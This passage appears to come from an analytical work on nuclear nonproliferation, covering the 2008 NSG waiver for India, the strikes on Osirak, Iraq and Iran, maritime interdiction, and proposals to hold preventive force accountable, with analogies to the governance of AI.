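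In *Statement by Prime Minister Dr. Manmohan Singh on the Nuclear Suppliers Group* (2008), Singh welcomed the end of the "technology denial regime" and took the waiver as recognition of India's good record. His view had some merit. India had not sold bomb technology abroad, and the NPT could not reward that restraint, because it recognizes as nuclear-weapon states only those that tested before 1967, and India first tested in 1974. The waiver also brought inspectors into reactors that would otherwise have had none.

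Opponents replied that other countries had given up the bomb in order to trade, and that India now had both the bomb and the trade. India could also burn imported uranium in its power stations and save its own scarce uranium for weapons. The Arms Control Association's *Statement on Civil Nuclear Cooperation with India* (2008) called the decision "a nonproliferation disaster of historic proportions". The Women's International League for Peace and Freedom (WILPF) said that the decision broke the rules of the NPT and that Washington had strong-armed six governments that objected, including Austria, Ireland and New Zealand.

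WILPF's legal claim is doubtful on the wording of the treaty. Article III forbids the sale of nuclear material to a non-nuclear state unless the material comes under safeguards, and the waiver covered only safeguarded plants. The waiver conflicts much more clearly with the 1995 conference, where the parties endorsed comprehensive safeguards as a condition for new supply contracts as part of the package that made the treaty permanent. In 2008, 45 of those parties dropped the condition for India, and the other 140 or so had no vote.

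The Group could have been fairer by publishing the list of good conduct it had before it as criteria open to any non-party. Pakistan, whose leading bomb scientist had sold enrichment technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea, would presumably have failed them for a reason everyone could see. Instead, the Group exempted India by name, which left the impression that the real qualification was friendship with the United States.

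The predicted disaster has not clearly happened. No party has left the NPT over the waiver, and India has not tested a nuclear weapon since 1998, though its arsenal has grown. Russia, France, Kazakhstan and Canada, among others, agreed to supply India with fuel or reactors. China sold Pakistan more reactors, claiming that they were covered by an agreement made before it joined the Nuclear Suppliers Group. The exception for India had made it harder for the Group to refuse this one. When India applied for full membership in 2016, China objected that members should belong to the NPT. The Group admits members by consensus, the same rule under which it approved the 2008 waiver, so the objection kept India out.

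### How much did the treaty achieve?

In March 1963 President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. More than sixty years later, nine countries have them. Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026) lists the five nuclear-weapon states the treaty recognizes, along with India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea, and cites an estimate of 12,241 warheads in January 2025, about 90% of them American or Russian. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty. South Africa built six bombs in secret, dismantled them and then joined. North Korea is the only country that joined the treaty and later acquired nuclear weapons.

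Comparing this outcome with Kennedy's numbers can overstate the treaty's success. Kennedy was describing what might happen if diplomacy failed, and he had reason to choose alarming figures because he was arguing for a ban on nuclear tests at the time. Many of the countries that signed the treaty had never wanted a bomb, so it can't be credited with their not having one.

The political scientists Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to address this problem in *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016). They estimated how willing each country was to join treaties in general and adjusted for it when comparing members with non-members. Countries that had ratified the NPT were still less likely to pursue nuclear weapons. This adjustment can miss reasons that no data set records, such as a private promise from Washington, so the result is evidence that the treaty helped but doesn't show how much.

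The treaty alone did not stop Taiwan, which ratified it in 1970 and worked towards a bomb anyway until American pressure ended the programme in 1988. Emery-Xu and colleagues likewise attribute the treaty's success largely to the great powers' decision to make it central to their foreign policy. The treaty and the pressure probably worked together. Inspectors had a legal right to look, and Washington could demand that an ally keep its own promise, which is easier than demanding obedience.

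### The treaty as a model for AI

Emery-Xu and colleagues, who study the governance of new technologies, propose a version of the treaty for AI that they call "NPT+". A few powers would have access to the most dangerous AI and agree on norms for its use, while the others would go without and receive economic benefits in compensation. Their main argument is based on precedent. They reviewed arms control treaties back to the mid-nineteenth century and found no clear case in which major powers accepted verified limits on developing a powerful weapon that they could not replace with another. They don't count the 1972 ban on biological weapons as an exception, because the great powers already had nuclear weapons, which served the purpose better. On this reading, a rule that did not exempt the strongest states would be fairer but would probably never be adopted.

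They also expect monitoring to be easier, because tracking goods that cross borders is less intrusive than tracking work inside a rival's laboratories. Cheating matters less too, because the tenth country to acquire the bomb changes the balance of power far less than the first.

They are frank about the cost. NPT+ would divide the world into haves and have-nots, and they see "probably no way" around that. They also make its value depend on three things that nobody yet knows:

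1. Can countries enjoy the benefits of AI without holding the dangerous technology or the inputs to it? If ordinary businesses need the same chips as a weapons programme, a ban on those chips will be very hard to sustain.
2. Will AI make it easy to cause great destruction against which there is no defence? If so, keeping it in few hands becomes urgent.
3. Will the temptation to take risks fade as the technology matures, as it did with nuclear weapons? If the leading AI developers always gain by cutting another corner, limiting their number only delays an accident.

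They do not claim to know the answers. They think it is too early to choose among this model, verified limits on everyone, and a single international monopoly of the kind Lilienthal's consultants wanted. Recent drafts of an AI agreement between the United States and China borrow parts of the NPT but differ over whether the leading states should be exempt.

The treaty's cut-off date would be hard to copy for AI. It was relatively easy to establish whether a state had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. AI capability rises by degrees, developers can keep a strong model to themselves, and many more companies may be able to match last year's frontier model this year. Someone would have to keep deciding who is exempt, a judgment the drafters avoided in 1968 by using a fixed date.

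The compensation would also differ. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest giving the have-nots access to advanced AI over the internet while the model stays on its owner's computers, so that they would share the benefits without receiving the weights. But the supplier of an online model can cut off a whole country within hours, whereas a country that has bought a reactor and a few years' fuel can keep generating electricity during a dispute with its supplier.

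## Force against suspected weapons programmes: Iraq, interdiction at sea and Iran

A Security Council veto can stop a finding by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) from having any consequences, and some governments have preferred to act on their own judgement. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, the United States and Britain led an invasion of Iraq in 2003, and Israel and the United States have bombed Iranian nuclear plants since June 2025. Eleven governments adopted a milder method in 2003, when they agreed to help each other stop suspicious cargoes in transit.

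### Osirak, 1981

On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a research reactor that France had sold to Iraq and that had not yet started up. The raid killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French engineer. Prime Minister Menachem Begin claimed that Iraq wanted the reactor's plutonium for bombs to use against Israel. Bombing the reactor once it was running could have spread radioactive material over Baghdad, which gave him a reason to act that summer.

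At the UN, Israel invoked its inherent right of self-defence. It could not claim that an Iraqi attack was imminent, because even by its own estimate an Iraqi bomb was several years away. Iraq had also joined the NPT, and IAEA inspectors had reported no violation. Israel replied that inspectors came only a few times a year and that Iraq could expel them once it had the material it needed. This was a fair criticism of the inspections, but Iraq's capability did not establish what it would do, which Israel claimed to know.

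The UN Security Council adopted Resolution 487 (1981) by 15 votes to 0, with the United States in favour. The Council condemned the raid as a "clear violation" of the UN Charter and noted that Israel had never joined the NPT. It also asked Israel to open its nuclear facilities to inspection and held that Iraq deserved redress. But it imposed no sanctions, and Israel neither paid nor let inspectors in. Begin announced that Israel would stop any enemy from developing weapons of mass destruction, a rule Israel did not apply to itself, although by most accounts it already had nuclear weapons.

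Using several new Iraqi sources, Braut-Hegghammer found in *Revisiting Osirak* that Israel's attack on the Osirak reactor triggered a covert Iraqi weapons programme that had not existed before. The attack also forced Iraq onto a slower and more difficult technical route, because without the reactor its scientists had to enrich uranium instead of making plutonium. They worked very inefficiently, but ten years later Iraq was on the threshold of a nuclear weapons capability.

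After the raid, Saddam Hussein committed to a tenfold increase in scientists and money, according to *Operation Opera Redux*, an article from the Modern War Institute at West Point, the US military academy. The article applies the political scientist Scott Silverstone's term "preventive war paradox", which describes a successful military operation that leaves the attacker less secure in the long run.

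Defenders of the raid point out that Iraq had no bomb when it invaded Kuwait in August 1990. They argue that a slower route to a bomb was what Israel needed, because the 1991 war interrupted the programme before Iraq could finish it. Dick Cheney, the US defence secretary during that war, later thanked the Israeli air force's former commander for making his job easier.

The dispute depends on what Saddam would have done with a working reactor. If he would have used it to make a bomb, the raid delayed that bomb by several years. But the reactor was poorly suited to producing plutonium, and its foreign suppliers would probably have cut off the fuel if they had caught Iraq misusing the reactor. However, Iraq was at war with Iran and had its own reasons to want a bomb, so it might have started a secret programme even if Israel had not attacked. Iraqi records can show when the programme began,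 but not what Saddam would have decided without the raid.

### The invasion of Iraq, 2003

Iraq's secret weapons programme affected how others judged the country for years. Inspectors visited Iraq's declared sites through the 1980s but missed the programme, and they learned its size only after the 1991 war. They then spent years dismantling it, but left in December 1998, shortly before an American and British bombing campaign. For the next four years, intelligence agencies had little new evidence and still regretted having underestimated Iraq.

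The 2002 US National Security Strategy proposed to "adapt the concept of imminent threat" to enemies who could strike without visible preparation. This was a serious argument, because Webster's *Caroline* test works best when an attacker has to gather an army first. But the strategy offered no new test. It warned other nations not to use pre-emption as a pretext for aggression, but did not explain who would tell a pretext from a real threat.

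In October 2002 the US intelligence agencies judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and, if left alone, would probably have a nuclear weapon within the decade. Much of the evidence was thin:

- Iraq had tried to buy aluminium tubes, which the CIA thought were for centrifuges that enrich uranium. Experts at the US Department of Energy thought they were more likely for artillery rockets.
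- Reports, partly based on forged documents, claimed that Iraq had sought uranium from Niger.
- An Iraqi defector, code-named Curveball, described mobile laboratories for making biological weapons. He later admitted that he had made the story up.

The State Department's intelligence bureau formally dissented from the judgement on Iraq's nuclear programme. Political leaders presented the case to the public with far fewer doubts than the analysts had.

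In November 2002 the Security Council unanimously gave Iraq a final opportunity to disarm, and inspectors returned that month. On 7 March 2003 Mohamed ElBaradei, head of the IAEA, told the Council that his inspectors had found no evidence of a revived nuclear programme. He also reported that the Niger documents were not authentic and that the tubes were probably not for centrifuges. Hans Blix, who led the search for chemical and biological weapons, had found no stockpiles. He thought Iraq was cooperating more than before, though still incompletely, and that the remaining work would take months.

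The invasion began less than two weeks later. Britain based its legal case on the Council's 1990 authorisation to use force, which dated from the war over Kuwait, rather than on prevention. It argued that Iraq's failure to disarm had revived that authorisation. The United States made the same argument but also mentioned self-defence. Most Council members did not accept that the old authorisation still applied. The two governments dropped a draft resolution that would have settled the point because they could not get enough votes.

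In Britain, Prime Minister Tony Blair decided whether Iraq had taken its final opportunity to comply. The attorney general asked him to confirm that Iraq had committed further breaches, and Blair's office replied that this was his unequivocal view. The official British inquiry led by John Chilcot, which reported in 2016, could not establish his grounds for it. Britain in effect treated the Security Council's resolution as letting each state judge Iraq's compliance for itself, although the Council had sent its own inspectors to check it.

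After the invasion, the United States and its allies sent the Iraq Survey Group, with more than a thousand staff, to look for the weapons. The group found only some old chemical munitions. In its 2004 report, it concluded that Iraq had destroyed its chemical stockpile and ended its nuclear programme in 1991. It also concluded that Saddam hoped to rebuild his capabilities once sanctions ended, so the invading governments were partly right about his ambitions, but they had claimed to know of existing weapons.

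The Chilcot inquiry found that Britain joined the invasion before exhausting the peaceful options, that Saddam posed no imminent threat, and that ministers had described the danger from his weapons with unjustified certainty. It estimated that at least 150,000 Iraqis, most of them civilians, had died by July 2009. The inquiry did not rule on whether the war was legal.

Iraq had destroyed many weapons in secret and without proper records, so it could not later prove they were gone. According to the Survey Group, Saddam also wanted Iran to believe that he might still have some. Iraq's answers to the inspectors therefore looked much the same whether or not it still had weapons. Blix had warned the Council in February 2003 not to conclude that weapons existed merely because nobody could account for them.

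UN inspectors, who could visit the sites, provided the most accurate evidence before the Iraq war. The two governments that had already committed troops gave that evidence the least weight. This failure prompted several proposals to hold governments accountable afterwards for the forecasts they act on.

### Stopping cargoes at sea

In December 2002 Spanish forces boarded the *So San*, a freighter sailing without a flag in the Arabian Sea, and found fifteen North Korean Scud missiles under sacks of cement. Yemen protested that it had bought them legally. The United States found no legal ground for seizing them and let the ship go. Five months later President Bush announced the Proliferation Security Initiative (PSI), through which governments coordinate the search and seizure of cargoes that might help build nuclear, chemical or biological weapons or the missiles to carry them.

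The initiative has no treaty, headquarters or budget. Its founders published a *Statement of Interdiction Principles* in September 2003, and more than a hundred governments have since endorsed it. An interdiction usually works like this:

1. An intelligence service learns of a suspicious shipment and passes the information to a government that can legally stop it.
2. If the ship is in port or in coastal waters, that country searches it under its own laws. A government can also refuse a suspicious aircraft permission to cross its airspace, or require it to land.
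3. If the ship is on the high seas, its flag state, the country where it is registered, normally has to agree before a foreign navy boards it. The law of the sea makes exceptions for piracy and ships without nationality, among others, but not for weapons cargoes in general.
4. If the searchers find prohibited goods, they need a further legal basis to keep them. Otherwise the ship sails on, as the *So San* did.

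The United States has sped up the third step through agreements with countries that register many foreign-owned ships. Under its agreement with Liberia, American forces may assume consent if Liberia does not answer within two hours.

The principles are aimed at states and non-state actors "of proliferation concern", meaning those that "the PSI participants involved establish should be subject to interdiction activities" because those actors are trying to develop, acquire or transfer the weapons. This definition refers to conduct, so participants cannot properly target a country merely because they dislike it. But they also decide whether the conduct has occurred. They publish neither a list of targets nor their evidence, and a country that thinks they have misjudged it has nowhere to appeal.

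The principles also do not cover everyone who holds such weapons. John Bolton, the US official who led the effort, said in 2003 that it focused on rogue states and terrorist groups. Participants with nuclear arsenals still move their own weapons and materials. China and India have not joined, and Chinese officials have questioned whether the interdictions are legal.

Interdiction at sea has a check that the bombing of Osirak lacked. The United States may decide alone that a cargo is dangerous, but it usually needs a port or flag state to agree before anyone opens the containers. That government has its own courts and trade to consider. If the suspicion is wrong, the damage is also limited, because the owner can get the cargo back.

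The success that supporters of the Proliferation Security Initiative (PSI) most like to cite is the *BBC China*, a German-owned ship that German and Italian authorities diverted to an Italian port in October 2003. It was carrying centrifuge parts to Libya from the smuggling network of the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan. Two months later Libya agreed to give up its weapons programmes. But John Wolf, a former US assistant secretary of state for nonproliferation, later described the operation as separate from the PSI, and Libya had been negotiating with Britain and the United States since before the seizure. Governments keep most interdictions secret, so outsiders cannot count how many have succeeded or how many of the ships stopped were carrying nothing illicit. Interdiction would work far better against smuggled AI chips than against model weights, which can cross a border over the internet.

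### The strikes on Iran

Before June 2025 the IAEA inspected Iranian facilities almost daily, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*. Outsiders therefore knew far more about Iran's declared plants than they had about Iraq in 2002, but they were much less sure about Iran's past and intentions.

In an assessment dated 31 May 2025, Director General Rafael Grossi concluded that the three undeclared sites with uranium traces had belonged to a structured nuclear programme that ran until the early 2000s. UN News (2025) reported that the Agency could not tell whether the material was still outside its control. The assessment contained no credible indication that such a programme was still running. The Board found Iran non-compliant on 12 June.

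Israel attacked the next day. Citing intelligence that it did not publish in full, it claimed that Iran had begun making components for a bomb and was close to a point of no return. The American intelligence agencies had told Congress in March that Iran was not building a nuclear weapon and that its supreme leader had not authorised one. President Trump dismissed this view. On 22 June the United States bombed three nuclear facilities, including the enrichment plant deep under a mountain at Fordow. Grossi told interviewers during the war that his inspectors had no proof of a systematic effort to build a bomb.

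Neither Israel nor the United States openly claimed a right to preventive war. Israel told the Security Council that it faced an existential and imminent threat and was already in an armed conflict with Iran. The two countries had fired missiles at each other in 2024, and if that conflict had never ended, Israel would not need a new imminent attack to justify each operation. The United States claimed collective self-defence with Israel. Many international lawyers rejected both claims, because months of calm had separated the exchanges and nobody had shown that Iran was about to use a weapon it did not yet have. IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) recalls past resolutions in which the agency's member states declared that an armed attack on peaceful nuclear facilities violates the UN Charter. The United States had voted to condemn such an attack in 1981, but in 2025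 it took part in one and could veto any Security Council resolution against itself.

#### How much damage?

Trump claimed the strikes had "obliterated" Iran's programme. A leaked early assessment by the Pentagon's intelligence agency put the delay at a few months, with low confidence. The CIA soon reported that several key facilities would take years to rebuild, and the Pentagon's spokesman estimated the delay at one to two years. Grossi thought Iran could be enriching some uranium again within months.

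These estimates differ partly because they measure different things. A country can lose a factory for several years and still be able to assemble a few hundred centrifuges elsewhere. The strikes destroyed or badly damaged all three enrichment plants known to have been working, according to Murphy (2026) in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* cites Iranian officials who said that enrichment had stopped. Grossi said in October 2026 that he saw no sign of Iran trying to repair or rebuild the damaged sites.

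Before the attacks, inspectors had verified all but eight of Iran's 440.9 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. The Agency's guidelines call for checking such material every month, but no inspector has seen it since June 2025. In early 2026, satellite pictures showed vehicles regularly moving around the entrance to a tunnel complex at Isfahan where Iran had stored some of the uranium, but the pictures could not show what the vehicles were carrying.

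Iran also has a fourth enrichment plant, at Isfahan, that nobody outside the country has inspected. Iran told the Agency about it in June 2025, and inspectors cancelled a visit planned for the day the bombing started. The Agency still does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material, according to the Associated Press's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed while it is under threat* (2026).

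#### What happened to the inspections

The IAEA withdrew all its inspectors by the end of June 2025 for their safety. On 2 July Iran's president signed a law that suspended cooperation with the agency. In September IAEA head Rafael Grossi and Iran's foreign minister agreed in Cairo on how inspections could resume. But Britain, France and Germany had already begun restoring older UN sanctions, which took effect on 28 September, according to the Arms Control Association's *Iran to Suspend IAEA Deal After UN Sanctions Return*. Iran formally ended the Cairo agreement on 20 November, after the IAEA's Board passed another resolution against Iran.

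Inspections had partly recovered by then. IAEA (2025) reported in November 2025 that inspectors had returned and checked many of the undamaged facilities. By late February 2026 they had visited each undamaged site at least once, except a power station under construction, according to The Journal's *UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to verify whether Iran has suspended all uranium enrichment*. Iran still kept them out of every bombed site.

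On 28 February 2026, two days after a round of indirect talks that Grossi had attended as an adviser, the United States and Israel attacked Iran again. Their strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and hit command posts, missile launchers and airfields as well as some nuclear sites. Trump has long insisted that the purpose of this war was to prevent an Iranian bomb, which is hard to reconcile with his claim that the first strikes had obliterated the programme. The choice of targets also suggests wider aims.

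Since heavy fighting died down in April, inspectors have returned only to the Bushehr nuclear power station, which runs on low-enriched Russian fuel. In November 2026 the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" and argued that no technical obstacle kept inspectors away. Russia, China and Iran answered that inspections could fully resume only after the hostilities ended and Iran received convincing guarantees against further attacks, according to Vestnik Kavkaza's *Moscow, Tehran, Beijing name condition for IAEA operations resumption in Iran*.

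Iran's legal position is weak. The IAEA maintains that a state cannot suspend its inspection agreement under any circumstances, although it has acknowledged that the attacks created an "unprecedented situation" (Hürriyet Daily News, *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*). Iran's reluctance is understandable as self-interest, because an honest report on where the uranium is would also show American planners where to bomb. The Soviet Union raised the same objection to Baruch's survey in 1946. The State Department has deepened the suspicion by offering up to $20 million for information on the programme, and Iran claims that the reward could tempt inspectors to spy for Washington.

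The public record supports the conclusion that Iran could have moved quickly towards a weapon in June 2025, which is weaker than the attackers' claim that it was doing so. Iran had enriched far more uranium to 60% than its civilian programme needed and had hidden relevant work in the past, which a government could reasonably have found alarming. But nobody has published evidence that Iran had decided by then to build a bomb.

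### Which programmes get attacked

The attacks on Iraq and Iran are the best known, but Fuhrmann, in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, counts more than a dozen occasions since 1941 on which states targeted nuclear facilities. Several of these took place during wars that had begun for other reasons. Iran itself bombed Osirak in September 1980, about eight months before Israel did, but caused little damage.

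Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010), in *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, collected every case they could find between 1941 and 2000 in which a state struck another's nuclear facilities or seriously considered it. Including the attacks that never happened matters, because a study of completed strikes alone would leave out decisions such as the American one not to bomb China in 1964. They then tested statistically what made a state more likely to attack or consider attacking. Three conditions raised the likelihood:

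- The two states had fought each other before.
- The state with the nuclear programme was highly autocratic.
- The two had very different foreign policy interests.

They found little evidence that fear of retaliation or international condemnation deterred attackers. That fits the case of Resolution 487, which did not change Israel's policy. The finding is weaker evidence about deterrence in general, because a government that immediately rules out an attack may leave no record of having considered it.

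In 2020 Fox and colleagues reran one of the calculations with the original data and code. They obtained the same coefficient for past violent conflict, 2.845, with a standard error of 1.006, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.9 to 4.8. The effect is clearly positive, but its size is very uncertain. The rerun confirms the arithmetic but does not test how Fuhrmann and Kreps decided which cases counted as serious consideration. With so few attacks, reclassifying one or two cases might change the results.

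The three conditions measure how hostile the two states are, not how close the target is to a bomb. Hostility is partly a sensible guide to danger, since the arsenal of an ally such as Britain does not threaten the United States. But an old enemy is also the state most likely to assume the worst about an ambiguous programme. Iraq in 2003 fits this pattern, although the data end before then.

### Do such attacks work?

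This dataset explains when states attack, but not whether attacking helps. *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, a policy brief from Harvard's Belfer Center, finds that the record does not support claims that air strikes always achieve their aim. Strikes can halt a programme for a time, but they can also drive it underground and give the attacker a false sense of security. The risk is greater when the target already has advanced nuclear skills, and Iran had far more of these skills in 2025 than Iraq had in 1981.

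The best case for force is Syria. In September 2007 Israel destroyed a building in the Syrian desert that the IAEA later judged was very likely a secret reactor. Israel had good evidence, including photographs from inside the building. President Bush had declined to bomb the site because the CIA, though confident that it was a reactor, had little confidence that Syria had a weapons programme. Syria never rebuilt the reactor. Four years later the country fell into civil war, and Islamic State later took control of the area, so the raid may have kept a reactor out of its hands. The war also makes it impossible to know whether Syria would have tried again.

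These cases show that a state with good intelligence can destroy a known facility, and that rebuilding it can take years. They don't establish a general success rate, because there are few cases, attackers choose targets they think they can destroy, and later events, such as the 1991 war in Iraq, soon make an attack's effects hard to isolate. Assessments also change over time. The attack on Osirak seemed a clear success in 1982 but much less of one in 1991, after inspectors had discovered Iraq's secret programme. There is even less evidence for predicting the effects of sabotaging AI projects, since no one has rebuilt or hidden an AI project after an attack.

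Iraq's nuclear programme ended in 1991, as the Iraq Survey Group confirmed in 2004. Bombing destroyed part of it, and inspectors found and dismantled much of the rest, including equipment the pilots had not known about. The inspectors had access because Iraq had lost a war and wanted relief from sanctions. Iran has not accepted comparable inspections after two rounds of bombing, and the IAEA cannot confirm where Iran's enriched uranium is.

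## Proposals to make preventive action accountable

In 2004, while the Iraq Survey Group was still searching for weapons, several writers considered when a state may act against a danger that is not yet imminent. *The Preventive Use of Force*, by the philosopher Allen Buchanan and the political scientist Robert Keohane, proposed penalizing governments for bad forecasts. The UN's High-level Panel wanted to leave the decision to the Security Council. *Preventive War*, by David Luban, a professor of law and philosophy, argued for forbidding preventive wars except against a few unusually aggressive states. All of them had to answer the argument that waiting for certainty may do far more harm than acting by mistake.

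### The argument from expected harm

On this argument, a government should stop a foreign programme now if

p × H > C

Here p is the probability that the programme will cause the feared harm if nobody stops it, H is the size of that harm, and C is the harm done by stopping it, measured in the same unit as H. If a programme has a 1% chance of killing ten million people, the expected harm is 100,000 deaths. An attack that would kill 10,000 people therefore passes the test, even though the programme is 99% likely to be harmless.

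Acting early can also mean smaller losses. Buchanan and Keohane observe that Britain and France had better reason to regard Germany as a threat in 1939 than in 1936, but that averting the threat by then meant greater losses. Waiting improves a government's estimate of the threat's probability (p) but increases the losses from averting it (C). In *Optimal War and Jus Ad Bellum* (2004), the law professors Posner and Sykes modelled the decision to use force against "rogue" states and argued that widening the right of self-defence may be proper under certain conditions.

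The formula leaves out how far attacking a programme would lower p. An attack rarely removes the danger altogether, and a badly judged one can raise p. The formula also leaves out alternatives such as inspections or a threat to retaliate, which might lower p nearly as much with far less harm and expense. And a government has no past cases from which to estimate p for a disaster that has never happened.

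### Bostrom's vulnerable world

*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2019), states the argument in its most general form. Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed), but the urn may contain a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nuclear weapons were grey because they need several kilograms of material that is very hard to produce. If a sheet of glass, a piece of metal and a battery had been enough to make one, any science student could have destroyed a city, and some of the world's billions of people would have done it.

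Bostrom's hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". This condition has three features:

- States cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing things that are illegal and that nearly everyone opposes.
- The world has no reliable way to make states cooperate when their vital security interests are at stake.
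- People and governments have very varied motives, and a few people would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He defines devastation as the death of at least 15% of the world's population, a fall of more than half in world output for over a decade, or something equally bad. Fifteen per cent of eight billion people is 1.2 billion, so a one-in-a-thousand chance of such an event amounts to 1.2 million expected deaths. With H this large, almost any preventive measure passes the test.

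Bostrom doubts that the world could stop inventing things or make everyone peaceful, so he considers two other remedies. The first is preventive policing thorough enough for a state to intercept any individual who began to prepare mass destruction. In his extreme version, everybody wears a tag with cameras and microphones, software analyses the recordings, and officers respond to suspicious behaviour. He calculates that this would cost $140 a person per year, less than 1% of world output. The second is global governance strong enough to compel reckless states. A state that refused to monitor its citizens because it valued their privacy would resemble a failed state that shelters pirates, since everyone else would bear the risk. The world might have to build both capacities beforehand, because a surveillance system takes years to set up and the warning might come only days ahead.

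The hypothesis does not settle who should hold this power. Bostrom writes that one superpower could theoretically be enough if it became dominant enough to impose a scheme on everyone else in an emergency. He also admits that surveillance could protect despots and that a captured world government might never allow an alternative, and he does not say whether the benefits outweigh the risks overall. In a response, the economist Robin Hanson (2018) doubts that technology is making the world more vulnerable in this way and warns against relying too much on governance.

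Bostrom also predicts that, if a few great cities were destroyed, the public would probably support jailing a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. This follows from the formula if H is large enough, though he isn't recommending it. The number of innocent parties a preventive policy would hit depends on how accurate the judge is and how rare real threats are.

### How many accusations would be false?

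Take an invented example. Forty countries run programmes that could be dangerous, and two of them really are. A judge examines all forty and is right 90% of the time, whether the programme is dangerous or harmless. On average, the results look like this:

| | Judge calls it dangerous | Judge calls it harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Really dangerous | 1.8 | 0.2 | 2 |
| Really harmless | 3.8 | 34.2 | 38 |
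| Total | 5.6 | 34.4 | 40 |

The judge accuses 5.6 programmes on average, and 3.8 of these accusations, about two in three, are false. Harmless programmes outnumber dangerous ones nineteen to one, so even a small error rate among them produces more false accusations than correct ones. Even if the judge were right 95% of the time, half the accusations would be false.

A government might still want to stop every accused programme. Suppose a dangerous programme would kill a million people and stopping any programme would cause 10,000 deaths. An accused programme has about a 32% chance of being dangerous, so allowing it to continue would cause about 320,000 expected deaths, far more than stopping it. A programme the judge has cleared has a 0.6% chance of being dangerous, or about 5,800 expected deaths, so the government should leave it alone.

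If a dangerous programme would instead kill a hundred million people, the expected harm from each cleared programme rises to about 580,000 deaths. Under the test, the government should then attack all forty programmes, including the 34 or so that the judge found harmless, so the judge's findings no longer affect the decision. The same reasoning applies to the attacking government's own programme if it is one of the forty, but governments tend to exempt themselves.

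The balance shifts the other way if false accusations create the danger. Braut-Hegghammer found that Iraq had no secret weapons programme until Israel bombed Osirak. In the example, attacking every accused programme removes 1.8 dangerous ones if the attacks always succeed. But if about 47% of the 3.8 harmless countries respond by starting a real weapons programme, there are as many dangerous programmes as before. A higher H then doesn't justify the attacks, because they no longer reduce the probability of the harm.

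### Buchanan and Keohane's scheme

Buchanan and Keohane start from the basic human rights of all people, including those in the country under suspicion. They think preventive war can be justified, but only within institutions that hold both its supporters and its opponents to account. Their scheme works roughly as follows:

1. The states that want to act make a contract with a diverse group of other states, as a condition of getting authorisation.
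2. They present their evidence to the UN Security Council and agree in advance to accept an impartial review.
3. If they get approval and act, an impartial body then checks whether their claims were accurate and their use of force proportionate. It also checks the claims of the states that opposed the action.
4. Depending on the findings, the states that intervened or the states that opposed them face sanctions.
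5. If the Council blocks the action, its supporters can take their case to a coalition of democratic states, which has its own procedures for accountability before and after.

The review works like a used-car warranty. Buchanan and Keohane cite the economist George Akerlof, who showed in 1970 that when buyers can't tell good cars from bad ones, they distrust them all. A guarantee gives buyers a reason to believe the seller. Similarly, a government that promises to pay if it is wrong risks little if its evidence is good, but a lot if it is exaggerating.

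The need to persuade other states could also reduce errors. If a second judge in the invented example is also right 90% of the time, and the government acts only when both judges accuse, about 81% of the joint accusations are true. But this rule misses 0.38 dangerous programmes on average, compared with 0.2 for a single judge. The improvement also requires the judges to make their mistakes independently, and two intelligence services that rely on the same defector will often be wrong together.

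#### Objections and replies

A powerful state might refuse to pay. Buchanan and Keohane suggest that it should deposit assets beforehand, as in the agreement that ended the hostage crisis between the United States and Iran in 1981. A deposit would work well for property damage, but it cannot compensate the people who died. If reviewers found an occupation unjustified, the occupying power would also lose much of its say over the country while keeping its duty to feed and protect the population.

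A permanent member of the Security Council could also veto the reviewers' report. To prevent this, Buchanan and Keohane adapt an idea from the lawyer Thomas Franck. Before any action, the Council would classify decisions on the review and its penalties as procedural. Procedural decisions need nine votes and cannot be vetoed. A permanent member could refuse to accept this, but it would have to do so before the war, when it still wanted the Council's approval.

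Buchanan and Keohane suggest that a great power might accept such terms to save money. Other countries paid about 80% of the cost of the 1991 war against Iraq, which the Council had approved, whereas the United States was paying over 80% of the cost of the 2003 war. This is a real incentive, but a government that believes its survival is at stake will probably pay for the war itself.

The coalition of democracies is the weakest part of the scheme. Buchanan and Keohane themselves quote the political scientist Inis Claude, who compared the veto to an electrical fuse, meant to disable the Security Council when great powers are in sharp conflict. If China vetoed an attack because it intended to defend the target, a vote by democracies would not make the attack safer. The states most likely to be accused would also have no seat in the coalition. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has since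 proposed a coalition of democracies for AI, which raises the same problem.

Penalties for opponents are also risky, because while they might discourage a state from protecting a guilty friend, they might equally persuade a state with honest doubts to keep quiet. In 2003 the states that doubted the American evidence about Iraq's weapons turned out to be right.

Preventive attacks also face a moral objection, because a country that has not attacked anyone seems to have done nothing that would justify attacking it. Calling the attack "defence" assumes what its supporters need to prove. The philosopher Steven Lee's *A Moral Critique of the Cosmopolitan Institutional Proposal* (2005) disputed Buchanan and Keohane's argument, and they replied in the same issue of the journal. Their original article refers to the criminal law of conspiracy, under which people can be guilty before they have hurt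 anyone. But a conspirator has agreed to commit a crime and gets a trial before being punished. The comparison therefore supports action only where there is evidence of a plan, not just a dangerous capability.

In a later paper, *Precommitment Regimes for Intervention*, Buchanan and Keohane explored arrangements in which states consent in advance to intervention against them under agreed conditions. Such intervention is much easier to defend because the target has agreed to it, but the most worrying states are the least likely to sign.

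### The UN panel's five criteria

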